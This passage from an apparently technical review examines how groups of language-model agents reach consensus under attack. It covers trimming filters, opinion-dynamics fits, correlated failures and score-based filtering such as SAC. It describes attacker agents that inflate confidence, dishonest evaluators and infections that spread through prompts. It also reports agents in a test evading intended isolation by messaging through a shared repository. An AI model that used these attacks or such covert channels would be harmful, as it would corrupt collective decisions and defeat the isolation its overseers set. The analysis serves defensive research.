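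No algorithm could guarantee this strict kind of validity against even one attacker. If nine agents claim nine different starting values, whichever value they settle on might be the attacker's. But invalid results were rare in the runs with attackers, so few of those runs probably failed because of the strict definition.

A more serious limitation is that both models are small and come from the same family. The larger one succeeded about four times as often as the smaller, so we can't infer from these results how often much larger models would fail. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) also reports that unfiltered agents failed where a suitable algorithm would have succeeded, but its experiments used an even smaller model.

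### A pull that no neighbour exerts

Other researchers have fitted formulas from the study of human opinion to groups of language models. The DeGroot model simply averages opinions, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a constant pull towards each agent's starting opinion. In these experiments, agents usually exchange short texts, and a separate model converts each text into a number.

The DeGroot model fits some groups of language-model agents very well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model discuss what kind of person the fictional Noah is. Groups of DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot formula almost exactly, with a total error of 0.009 over 20 rounds, while groups of Mistral Large agents had an error of 1.10. The test favoured the DeGroot model because the prompt told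 agents to combine the others' messages with their own earlier opinions, and the researchers chose a fictional person so that the agents would have few existing views about him.

On real topics, the final opinion can depend more on the model than on where the agents start. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on subjects such as bitcoin and veganism. Disagreement shrank exponentially, at close to the rate graph theory predicts for plain averaging. But the final opinions differed from the predicted average by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it.

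The prompts also told agents how much weight to give their own opinions, such as 80% for a self-confident agent. When the prompts left out these weights, the final spread of opinions doubled from 0.083 to 0.165, so the instructions caused part of the averaging.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured the pull directly. They fitted a formula in which each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' average, its starting opinion and a fixed opinion that depends on the model and topic. Including the fixed opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Opinions run from −1, against, to 1, in favour. The table gives four of the nine fits, all with groups of 30 agents:

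| Model and topic | Weight on own opinion | Weight on all neighbours together | Weight on fixed opinion | Fixed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.60 | 0.016 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.61 | 0.172 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The starting opinion gets the small remaining weight. W-MSR allows any positive minimum weight, but in the first row the agents split a weight of just 0.004 among their neighbours. With weights that small, the guaranteed speed of agreement is close to zero.

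The fixed opinion also breaks the safety guarantee that agents stay within their initial range. If every Llama agent starts the gun-control discussion at −0.5, the fitted formula moves them all to −0.11 in one step, and they eventually agree at about 0.7. Trimming their messages would make no difference because the fixed opinion, not a message, causes the shift.

Clipping would keep them in range, but it could prevent agreement. Suppose four such agents in a complete network start at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with F = 1. The pull would take the agent at 0.3 higher, so clipping keeps it at 0.3. The others discard its value and rise to 0.2, the highest value they keep. Three agents then stay at 0.2 and one at 0.3.

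The fitted weights describe average behaviour under one set of prompts, which kept reminding agents of their assigned stance. Probine and colleagues also caution that the fixed opinion may partly reflect how they scored the texts.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches the behaviour of several model families, whereas Probine and colleagues found almost no pull towards starting opinions. The difference may be partly one of definition, because Abedini and colleagues let each agent's innate belief include biases from training. In their model, a group may settle into lasting disagreement, and one sufficiently stubborn and persuasive agent can dominate the rest.

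### What gets lost in the wording

When agents exchange text, the receiver may read a different opinion from the one the sender held. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every model it tested distorted opinions in its own way. GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, a Llama model shifted them all downwards, and a Claude model exaggerated mainly the negative ones. In groups that updated by averaging, uneven distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups whose agents stayed anchored to their starting opinions drifted less.

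Even a small distortion can defeat trimming if it affects every message. Suppose four agents in a complete network all hold 0.50, but each reads the others' texts as 0.48. With F = 1, each agent discards one 0.48, keeps the other two and moves to about 0.487. If every message is read 0.02 too low in every round, all four agents are at about 0.23 after 20 rounds. They agree throughout, although none of them meant to report a value below its own. The safety lemma doesn't rule out this drift because it assumes that normal agents' messages carry their true values.

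Sending numbers alongside the text, as Berdoz and colleagues did, avoids this problem for the values. The accompanying reasons can still influence the model, and a filter that sorts numbers does not screen them.

### When copies of a model fail together

The theorems of classical Byzantine fault tolerance cover any set of up to F misbehaving agents, including agents that fail together for the same reason. They don't assume independent failures, although *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several models jointly approve decisions, states that classical Byzantine fault tolerance does. Independence matters when an operator uses failure rates to choose F.

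Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of failing. If failures are independent, the chance that more than three fail is about 0.1%, so F = 3 looks safe. If the agents are copies of one model and always fail together, that chance is 5%, about fifty times as high.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two copies of a model fail together when one hands work to the other. Over 18,000 tasks, which included pairs of different models for comparison, both copies failed in 90.0% of the cases where at least one did. For two independent agents that each failed 10% of the time, the figure would be about 5%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association between the agents' failures, but choosing that model from a different company made no further difference. The tasks did not involve reaching consensus, and one agent's mistake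 could affect the next through the handover. Still, the comparison between models suggests that sharing a model contributes to joint failure.

Different models make similar mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Mixing the best available models may therefore provide less protection than it appears to.

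Shared weaknesses can undermine a filter in two ways. One malicious prompt that works on every copy of a model can push the number of misbehaving agents above F. The copies can also start with the same wrong belief and then follow the rule. They all count as normal in that case, so F remains correct and the theorem still holds, but the safe range may not contain the right answer. Even if one agent starts at the right value, trimming can discard that value like any other honest outlier.

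The number of misbehaving agents can also grow during a run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a malicious prompt can spread from agent to agent through their messages. The guarantee then holds only while at most F agents are infected. Extra links can increase robustness, but they can also speed up the infection.

### Links that nobody planned

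The real network may also differ from the one its designer checked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another completely. About 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days by creating directories in a shared repository for software packages.

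These agents were not trying to agree on a number, so the incident is not evidence about consensus itself. But a filter can only trim values that pass through it. If agents can also read one another's values elsewhere, more links make the network more robust in theory but also let an attacker's values reach the model untrimmed. The agents also chose their own names on the message board, whereas the safety lemma requires each agent to know who sent each value.

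## Does trimming help language-model agents agree on a number?

Anand and Pappas put a trimming filter in front of language-model agents. With the filter, groups on a complete network that had often failed to agree almost always succeeded, but it made little difference on the one incomplete network they tried. They conclude that the benefit depends on how much robustness the network already provides, but their results fit this explanation poorly.

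### The set-up

Each run on the complete network had 15 normal agents and B attackers. The agents used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 3 billion parameters. The normal agents started at random values and had to agree on an integer from 0 to 50. In each round, an agent read its current value and the numbers the others proposed in the previous round, then replied with a new number. Its prompt included the number of agents and the number of rounds in the run, but it had no memory of earlier rounds. The prompt also instructed normal agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals, which comes close to explaining how to solve the task.

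A run succeeded if all 15 normal agents held the same number in the final round, so a single normal agent that was off by one made the run fail. Any common number counted, even one outside the normal agents' initial range, so the experiment tested agreement but not safety.

Some attackers were prompted to propose numbers near 50 and others to propose numbers near 0, to split the normal agents into groups. The attackers did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas call them Byzantine, but each attacker sent the same number to all its neighbours, so they were malicious in the theory's sense.

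The filter sorts the values an agent receives and drops the F largest and the F smallest, regardless of the agent's own value. The model then receives its own value and the remaining ones, but its answer can fall outside their range. F equaled B in every test except one.

### Results on the complete network

The main test had 30 runs for each number of attackers, B. Without the filter, the success rate fell steadily as B rose. With 15 normal agents, the limit n ≥ 3B + 1 allows up to seven attackers, but the groups often failed with B well below seven. With the filter, close to 100% of runs succeeded, even with more than seven attackers.

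Anand and Pappas then varied the conditions, with ten runs per setting. They started with temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. The main test used a temperature of 0.5.

| Temperature | B = 0, no filter | B = 2, no filter | B = 2, filter | B = 4, no filter | B = 4, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
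| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The filter helped at all three temperatures. Two attackers did no visible harm at 0.3 but kept every group from agreeing at 0.7. Randomness alone can't explain this failure, since 90% of groups agreed at 0.7 without attackers. The added randomness seems to make the agents easier to disrupt.

The next test gave unfiltered groups more time:

| Attackers | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
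|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Two | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Six | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Extra rounds did not make up for the presence of six or nine attackers. This may be partly because the experiment counts only the last round, and a group that agrees in round 12 can disagree again by round 30. If each of the 15 agents had an independent 2% chance of straying in the final round, about a quarter of groups would fail even if they had agreed one round earlier. The failure rate without attackers was roughly the same, at 13 out of 50 runs at temperature 0.5 across all the tests.

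Ten runs per setting is very few. In these smaller tests, Anand and Pappas measured unfiltered groups with two attackers at temperature 0.5 five times, and the success rates were 10%, 40%, 70%, 20% and 30%. Three of these rates come from the table above, where the number of rounds varied, but success did not rise or fall steadily with the number of rounds. If the true rate were the same each time, a spread this wide would occur about one time in twenty. A single cell can therefore be off by 30 percentage points or more, so small differences between cells are not evidence of a real difference.

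The main effect is much too large to be noise. Across the five measurements, 17 of 50 runs succeeded, or 34%. With the filter, all 20 runs with two attackers at this temperature succeeded.

The last test fixed F at 6, although there were fewer than 6 attackers. The final two columns show how many values each agent would see, assuming the filter applies to the other agents' proposals, as the prompts imply.

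| Attackers | No filter | Filter with F = 6 | Values received | Values left after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 30% | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 18 | 6 |

This result could be somewhat reassuring to an operator who knows only an upper bound on the number of attackers. Anand and Pappas explain it by noting that the surviving values are tightly clustered, even though the filter discards many honest ones.

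### Why the filter worked against more than seven attackers

Anand and Pappas attribute the filter's success against more than seven attackers to a weak attack. Beyond the 3B + 1 limit, at least one attack can succeed, but others may still fail. Their attackers pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas warn that an attacker who stayed inside the honest range might evade the filter.

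A simpler reason is that the theory also predicts success with eight or nine attackers, however clever they are, for agents that average the values they keep. Because these attackers had to broadcast, the network needs at least 2F + 1 agents to tolerate F attackers, a limit that 15 normal agents satisfy with up to 14 attackers. This filter always drops 2F of the received values, so it needs one more agent and tolerates up to 13.

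To see why, we can sort the values of all n agents and call the middle n − 2F values the core. We assume each normal agent averages its own value with the values left after trimming.

1. An agent whose own value is in the core keeps all the other core values. Its new value is exactly the core's average.
2. An agent below the core keeps every core value except the lowest. Its new value falls short of the core's average by 1/(n − 2F) of the distance between its old value and that lowest core value.
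3. An agent above the core overshoots the average in the same way.

After one round, the normal agents' spread is therefore at most 1/(n − 2F) of its initial size. With four attackers and F = 4, n is 19 and the spread shrinks to an eleventh or less. Fifteen random values between 0 and 50 span about 44 on average, so the normal agents would be at most about 4 apart after one round and 0.4 after two. With nine attackers and F = 9, the spread would shrink to a sixth or less each round.

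A more sophisticated attacker could shift the number averaging agents settle on, but it could not stop them from agreeing as long as it had to send every agent the same message. Language models may not average, so in-range attacks could still prevent them from agreeing. The experiment doesn't test this possibility or attackers who send different messages to different agents.

### Everyone already has the same list

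The failures without the filter are harder to explain than the successes with it. On a complete network where everyone broadcasts, every agent has the same list of values, made up of its own and those it receives. If all the agents took a plain average of that list, attackers' values included, they would agree after one round. The three working thermometers did this when they all jumped to 27.5. The general condition, given by Yazici and colleagues, is that the network is complete and all agents give the same weight to the same sources.

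Plain averaging could take the group outside its safe range, but the result would still count as a success in this experiment. By that measure, agents that simply averaged would have succeeded against any number of broadcasting attackers. The unfiltered groups failed because the models gave different answers to essentially the same question. Anand and Pappas similarly describe the gap as one between what prompted models do and what a resilient rule could achieve, though here even a rule with no resilience would have been enough.

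The agents already had a common source of information, so trimming can't have helped by giving them one. Trimming makes the list shorter and its numbers more alike. In the test with F = 6 and no attackers, the core has three values and each agent sees two of them. At the start, those three values span about 6 on average, compared with 44 for the full list. An agent that copies either number it sees, or picks anything in between, ends up close to the other agents.

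Trimming also hides the values of agents that are slow to join the consensus. Suppose there are four attackers, two sending high values and two sending low ones. Eleven normal agents have settled on 25, while two are still slightly below it and two slightly above. With F = 4, the filter removes the values of the four attackers and the four stragglers from the core. Every agent, including the stragglers, then sees only 25s from the others, so the choice is obvious even to a small model.

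If this explanation is right, trimming should help language-model agents when nobody is attacking, whereas it only slows agreement among averaging agents in a complete network without attackers. The rise from 60% to 100% at B = 0 is weak evidence for this. Unfiltered groups without attackers succeeded in 37 of 50 runs (74%) at temperature 0.5, and at that rate ten successes in a row would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

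### The incomplete network

Anand and Pappas also tested one densely linked incomplete network. They checked every possible division of the agents and found that the partition condition holds for up to four attackers and fails for five. Without the filter, the agents usually agreed when there were up to four attackers and did worse when there were more. With the filter, they did at least as well against up to four attackers, but seldom much better.

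The drop after four attackers does not confirm the theorem. The partition condition applies only to agents that trim and average, not to agents without a filter. It also assumes that attackers can send different values to different neighbours. The unfiltered agents may have done worse simply because there were more attackers.

According to Anand and Pappas, the filter added little because the honest majority on this dense network was already robust. But the filter helped most on the complete network, which does not fit this explanation. No network with the same number of agents is more robust, and with 15 normal agents the complete network meets the partition condition for up to seven attackers instead of four. If robustness made the filter unnecessary, the filter should have helped least there.

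Part of the contrast is arithmetic, since a filter can't add much to a success rate that is already high. What needs explaining is why the unfiltered agents did better on the incomplete network in the first place. Several things differed at once:

- On a complete network, every normal agent hears every attacker. On an incomplete one, an agent may hear only some of them.
- Agents on a complete network have more numbers to read. A small model may handle a short list better than a long one. Berdoz and colleagues found less agreement in larger groups, but in their experiment the length of the input grew along with the group.
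- There was only one incomplete network, so its size or the attackers' positions could account for the result.

### A smaller game with a different model

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest follow-up, *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reuses the filter in a game with three normal agents and one attacker on a complete network. The normal agents run on Qwen3.5-9B and have ten rounds to agree on an integer from 0 to 20. They exchange short messages as well as numbers, and the filter removes both. Each setting has 1,000 games, far more than in the earlier study.

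Trimming helped here too, but much less. Against an attacker that chose random numbers, it raised the success rate from 30% to 66%. Against one that always chose the end of the range farthest from the normal agents' average, it raised the rate from 24% to 37%. It also helped against the more persuasive attackers, but success rates against them stayed below 50%.

One likely reason is the group's small size. Each normal agent receives three numbers and keeps only the middle one, so the core has two values. Suppose the normal agents hold 4, 10 and 16 and the attacker sends 20. The agents at 4 and 10 each keep 16, while the agent at 16 keeps 10. In the larger groups, trimming left the agents with lists that mostly overlapped, but here it can leave some agents with a number above their own and others with one below. Agents that averaged would still converge, because the spread of their values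 would at least halve every round.

The agents' personalities may also matter. Ju and colleagues prompted one of the three normal agents to be stubborn and another to be suggestible. If the stubborn agent refuses to move, it is in effect a second malicious agent, and the filter is designed to handle only one.

Without an attacker or a filter, these groups succeeded in 46% of games. Groups that used the filter did better even with the random attacker present, which again suggests that the filter does more than remove attackers' values. Ju and colleagues did not test the filter without an attacker, so the comparison is indirect.

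How often agents agree depends heavily on the model. In the same game with no attacker, five of six other models agreed in at least 92% of games. The attacker that went to the far end of the range cut the six models' success rates to between 45% and 82%. None of these groups used a filter, so we don't know how much trimming would have helped them, but a result from one model with 3 billion parameters is a poor guide to how often other models need trimming.

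Ju and colleagues also ran groups of six agents on several networks, without a filter or an attacker, for up to 20 rounds. The sixth agent took part, but only the other five had to agree.

| Network | Groups that agreed |
|---|---|
| Star with a stubborn agent at the centre | 80% |
| Complete | 38% |
| Star with a neutral agent at the centre | 24% |
| Ring | 11% |
| Line | 3% or 13%, depending on where the sixth agent sat |

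The most successful network, the star, is one of the least robust (it is only 1-robust). When its central agent barely changes its number, the others receive one steady value and can adopt it. Robustness therefore doesn't predict how well unfiltered models agree. Reading fewer numbers doesn't guarantee agreement either, since agents on the ring read only two each and did worse than agents on the complete network.

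*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the links. Groups of 12 agents discussed whether a claim was true. On every network, each agent read one neighbour's view per round, so the length of the input did not change. Switching between four kinds of network changed a group's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching models changed it by up to 0.82. These figures don't measure how often the groups agreed, and the agents had no filter.

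### Separating the explanations

To test whether robustness matters, an experiment should vary it while keeping fixed how many values, and how many attackers, each agent hears. Sixteen agents, two of them malicious, would be enough:

| Network | Values each normal agent receives | Values from attackers | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 | 2 | 8-robust |
| Ring where each agent hears the eight before it, with the attackers at opposite points | 8 | 1 | 4-robust |
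| Two complete groups of eight with one cross-link per agent, and an attacker in each group linked to the other attacker | 8 | 1 | 1-robust |

On the second and third networks, agents read equally long lists with one attacker in each. If robustness makes a filter unnecessary, unfiltered agents should do better on the ring than in the two groups, and trimming should help less there. If the length of the list or the number of attackers in it matters more, these two networks should give similar results and the complete network should give different ones. Placing four attackers at equal distances around the ring would then separate the effect of list length from that of the number of attackers, because each normal agent would hear two attackers while still reading eight values.

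*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. It compared fixed networks with networks whose links were reshuffled before every interaction, while each agent kept the same number of links. As a similar further control in the number game, a program could draw eight new senders for each agent in every round, always including one attacker. Any difference from the fixed ring would then come from who hears whom over time.

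Tests on each network should also compare trimming with no filter, with deleting the same number of values at random, and with deleting only the attackers' values. If random deletion works as well as trimming, the benefit comes from shorter lists. If trimming beats both random and attacker-only deletion, even when there are no attackers, the benefit comes from removing disagreement among the normal agents.

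All this would take many more runs. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80% with reasonable reliability takes about 80 runs per setting, eight times as many as in the smaller tests by Anand and Pappas. Recording the final values would also help, by showing whether failed groups missed by one or never came close, and whether successful ones stayed within their initial range.

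## Can the same idea filter written answers, and does the network's shape matter?

Trimming works on numbers because an agent can sort them and discard both ends. Written answers have no natural order, so if five agents each write a paragraph about what a contract allows, none of the paragraphs is the highest or the lowest. Converting each text into a list of coordinates, as many language tools do, doesn't help much. With 100 coordinates, an agent would need 102 answers to find a safe point against one attacker, and the most central answer may still be wrong.

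Researchers have instead scored each answer for quality, which gives agents numbers they can sort, and then filtered or weighted the answers by score. The protection depends on who does the scoring, because an attacker who can influence the scores can get a bad answer past the filter.

### Three ways to score an answer

The sender can score its own answer. In CP-WBFT, a method from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, each answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. The group then decides in two steps:

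1. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.
2. The group selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

In one version of the method, agents state their confidence in their replies. In the other, a small classifier called a probe estimates it from the model's internal activations.

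An attacker can defeat the first version by lying about its confidence. Suppose six normal agents in a complete network answer 42 with confidence 0.95, and an attacker answers 17 with confidence 1. A simple vote would choose 42, but under CP-WBFT all six agents switch to 17. The probe makes lying harder, but only if someone trustworthy can inspect every agent's model, including the attacker's.

Separate evaluators can do the scoring instead. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, in which worker agents write answers and evaluator agents judge them. Each evaluator rates every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and sound logic. The evaluators exchange their ratings and combine them using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the ratings. The answer with the highest combined score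 wins. A worker gains nothing by claiming to be confident, so an attacker has to control evaluators or mislead them.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Jo estimated that two voting schemes would have chosen correctly on 64 and 50, based on assumptions about which answer each scheme would accept. Most of the evaluators were much more capable models than the workers. The evaluators might have done as well by answering the questions themselves, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

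On one question, Jo added dishonest evaluators to eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave an attacker's answer full marks and every other answer zero. A correct answer won with up to six dishonest evaluators, but the attacker's answer won with seven, even though most evaluators were still honest. An ordinary median of the total scores would not have chosen the attacker's answer. With seven dishonest evaluators, the median for an honest worker's answer is the lowest honest score it received, and the median for the attacker's answer is the highest honest score it received, so the best answer would have had 66 out of 100 and the attacker's 39. The geometric median probably failed because seven identical ratings all pull in the same direction, while eight ratings that differ partly cancel out. The honest evaluators differed so much that one correct answer received 19 from one of them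 and 100 from another. Jo acknowledges that the scoring needs to become more reliable.

A third option is for each agent to score the answers it receives. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). An attacker can't change a receiver's scores by reporting false ones, but it can write an answer that the receiver misjudges. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which agents that had noticed a bug accepted the same faulty code once it carried a comment claiming the bug had been corrected.

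### How Self-Anchored Consensus works

SAC adapts W-MSR by using an agent's score for its own answer as the reference point. Let x be the question, rᵢ(t) agent i's answer in round t, and Mᵢ its language model. The scoring function φᵢ is a prompt that asks the same model to rate an answer from 0 to 1. Each agent first answers the question alone and scores its answer, which gives sᵢᵢ(0). In every round, it then does the following:

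1. It sends its current answer, rᵢ(t), to its neighbours.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer:

 sᵢⱼ(t) = φᵢ(x, rⱼ(t))
3. It finds the neighbours whose answers score strictly below its own, so that sᵢⱼ(t) < sᵢᵢ(t). It discards the F lowest of these, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It gives its model the question, its current answer, and the remaining answers with their scores. The reply is its next answer:

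 rᵢ(t+1) = Mᵢ(x, rᵢ(t), all pairs (rⱼ(t), sᵢⱼ(t)) that it kept)

 It then scores this new answer.

The prompt in step 4 tells the model to prefer answers with higher scores but to keep its own if it believes that answer is correct.

Suppose F = 2 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Under SAC, it discards the answers scored 0.2 and 0.4 and shows its model the other two. W-MSR would also have discarded the 0.9. SAC trims only the lower end because a high score is supposed to mean a good answer, so it never removes a wrong answer that the agent scores above its own.

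SAC also requires more computation than trimming numbers. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice per round, so seven agents make 91 calls over six rounds.

### What the network condition guarantees

Lee and colleagues recommend an (F + 1)-robust network and derive two properties from it. They count agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers as "Byzantine", although these agents would be normal under the theory's definition, and they call all agents that are neither wrong nor attackers "reliable". In SAC, F therefore has to cover both the attackers and the agents that give wrong answers.

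The first property is that a reliable agent never keeps an answer it scores below the lowest score it would give to any reliable agent's answer. The proof is the same as for the safety lemma, with scores in place of values. An agent could keep a worse answer only if it had more than F unreliable neighbours. This argument works on any network. Robustness here only ensures that each agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer remains after trimming.

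The minimum can be very low. If an agent misjudges one reliable neighbour's correct answer and scores it 0.1, it can keep an attacker's answer scored 0.2 without violating the property. Lee and colleagues state the property for all agents, but it can fail for unreliable ones. A weak agent that scores its own wrong answer 0.1 won't discard an attacker's answer scored 0.2, even if it scores every reliable agent's answer 0.9.

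The second property is that after each agent has discarded up to F neighbours, at least one agent still has directed paths to all the others, because removing F incoming links per agent leaves an (F + 1)-robust network at least 1-robust. The agent with paths to all the others may be an attacker, so this property doesn't justify Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the reliable agents stay connected to one another.

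The square with a diagonal is a counterexample. It is 2-robust, so it meets the condition for F = 1. Suppose agent 1, which is linked to everyone, is an attacker. Agents 2 and 3 each score the other's answer below all the others, including their own, so they discard it. Agent 2 then hears only from the attacker, and the other reliable agents no longer hear from agent 2. To rule this out, the reliable agents would have to form an (F + 1)-robust network on their own. This is guaranteed if the whole network is (2F + 1)-robust.

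Neither property guarantees that the agents will agree, that their answers will settle or that any answer will be correct. In the experiments, answers sometimes kept changing. The RTE benchmark tests whether agents can tell if one sentence follows from another. On the complete network, the stronger agents' accuracy on RTE started at 79%, then was 70%, 77%, 70%, 78%, 69% and 79% over six rounds. If the experiment had stopped after five rounds, SAC would have appeared to do considerable harm.

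Most of the experiments used seven agents and F = 3. W-MSR needs at least ten agents to guarantee agreement against three Byzantine agents. Seven are enough against three malicious agents, but only if the network is complete. Even then, W-MSR guarantees agreement within a range, which does not determine which written answer is right. When SAC produces correct answers in these groups, the success must be mainly due to the agents' ability to judge answers.

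### Why checkable answers are different

When agents only have to agree on a number, no number is right in itself, so they can't tell an honest outlier from a lie.

A check can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the task is to find a prime factor of 8,051, and one agent proposes 83. Any agent can divide 8,051 by 83, get exactly 97 and accept the answer, even if everyone else proposes something different. Repeating a wrong answer doesn't help an attacker, because the division will still leave a remainder.

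With a perfect scorer, SAC would need a much less robust network. If correct answers always score 1 and wrong ones 0, an agent with a wrong answer discards nothing and adopts any correct answer it sees, while an agent with a correct answer keeps it. Correct answers spread by one link per round, and every normal agent ends up with one if the normal agents are connected, even in a line, and at least one of them starts with a correct answer. Attackers could prevent this only by separating some normal agents from the others.

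No network is robust enough to make up for a poor scorer. If every agent scores the same wrong answer highly, the filter keeps that answer, and more links help it spread.

The tasks in the SAC experiments fall between these extremes. A solution to a mathematics problem is often hard to check without solving the problem again, and SAC's scoring prompt instructs the model to do so before it rates an answer. An agent's ability to judge answers is therefore closely tied to its ability to solve the problems. If it often solves a problem correctly but slips occasionally, scoring gives it another chance to notice the slip. If it consistently makes a particular mistake, it will probably approve the same mistake in other agents' answers. Using several models reduces this risk but does not remove it, because different models often share wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues found.

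Lee and colleagues say overconfidence is a likely cause of failure. A weak agent that is sure of a wrong answer gives correct answers low scores and discards them. With F = 3 and four neighbours, it may keep only one neighbour's answer.

### How well SAC worked

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with the version of CP-WBFT in which agents state their own confidence. Most groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker, and ran for six rounds. The weak agents used a less capable model but followed the protocol, so they count as normal here.

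The table gives the share of questions on which most normal agents ended with the correct answer. Ranges show how the results varied across networks. The last column shows how SAC changed the average accuracy of the strong agents.

| Benchmark | Strong model | Attackers | CP-WBFT | SAC | Strong agents, before and after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 38–49% | 78–79% | 77–81%, then 77–80% |
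| MATH-500, 500 problems | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 47–50% | 73–75% | 68%, then 71–72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 0% | 77–83% | 74–78%, then 67–70% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100%, then 93% |
| Commonsense170k, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 17–27% | 77–83% | 83–84%, then 78–82% |
| Five other commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 38–39% | 55–56% | 52–53%, then 55–56% |

The first four benchmarks are mathematics problems, and AIME and HMMT are competitions for school students. SAC did much better than CP-WBFT on every benchmark. It also raised the weak agents' accuracy on MATH-500 from 42–44% to 55–60%, but the weak agents gained nothing on the benchmarks in the last row.

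HMMT-25 is in one respect the hardest of these tests, because three of the seven agents were attackers, but it is also the easiest in that all four normal agents had solved every problem before exchanging any messages. A simple vote among all seven agents would therefore have been right every time. SAC kept most but not all of that accuracy. The result shows that SAC can limit the damage from bad messages, but it can't show that exchanging messages helped.

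Similar doubts apply to the other rows. Lee and colleagues don't report how often a vote before any exchange would have been right, or what happens if agents score and exchange answers but discard none. We therefore can't tell how much of SAC's success comes from trimming, from showing agents the scores, or from having four good agents out of seven.

All the tests used one kind of attack, in which the attacker sent a stored answer that a weak model had given to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1. This attack targets CP-WBFT's reliance on stated confidence, which SAC ignores. An answer to the wrong question is also likely to look wrong to an agent that tries to solve the problem itself. A common mistake, or a persuasive argument for one, would have been a stronger test of SAC.

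Replacing the two weak agents with attackers made little difference. In tests on 30 MATH problems with a complete network, SAC produced a correct majority on 87% of the problems with one attacker, 83% with two and 93% with three. These results differ by only one to three problems, which suggests that the agents recognized this attack easily, however many attackers used it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the network's shape matters. Every network tested was (F + 1)-robust, so we don't know whether SAC fails when that condition is not met. The seven-agent networks were also nearly identical. With F = 3, they had to be 4-robust, which takes at least 18 of the 21 possible links. The "sparse" network, which used the fewest links that give maximum robustness, therefore had only three fewer links than the complete one. Tests with nine agents allowed more variation, but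 the results for the four networks differed by only one problem out of 30.

### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

Other experiments compare networks that differ more from one another, although their agents don't trim. Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems in which language-model agents worked together on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. The other agents didn't know that it was faulty.

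| Shape | Systems and number of agents | Average drop, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, with messages going one way | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | 23.7 |
| Flat, with messages going both ways | Camel (2), SPP (2 to 5) | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical, with both kinds of link | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | 5.5 |

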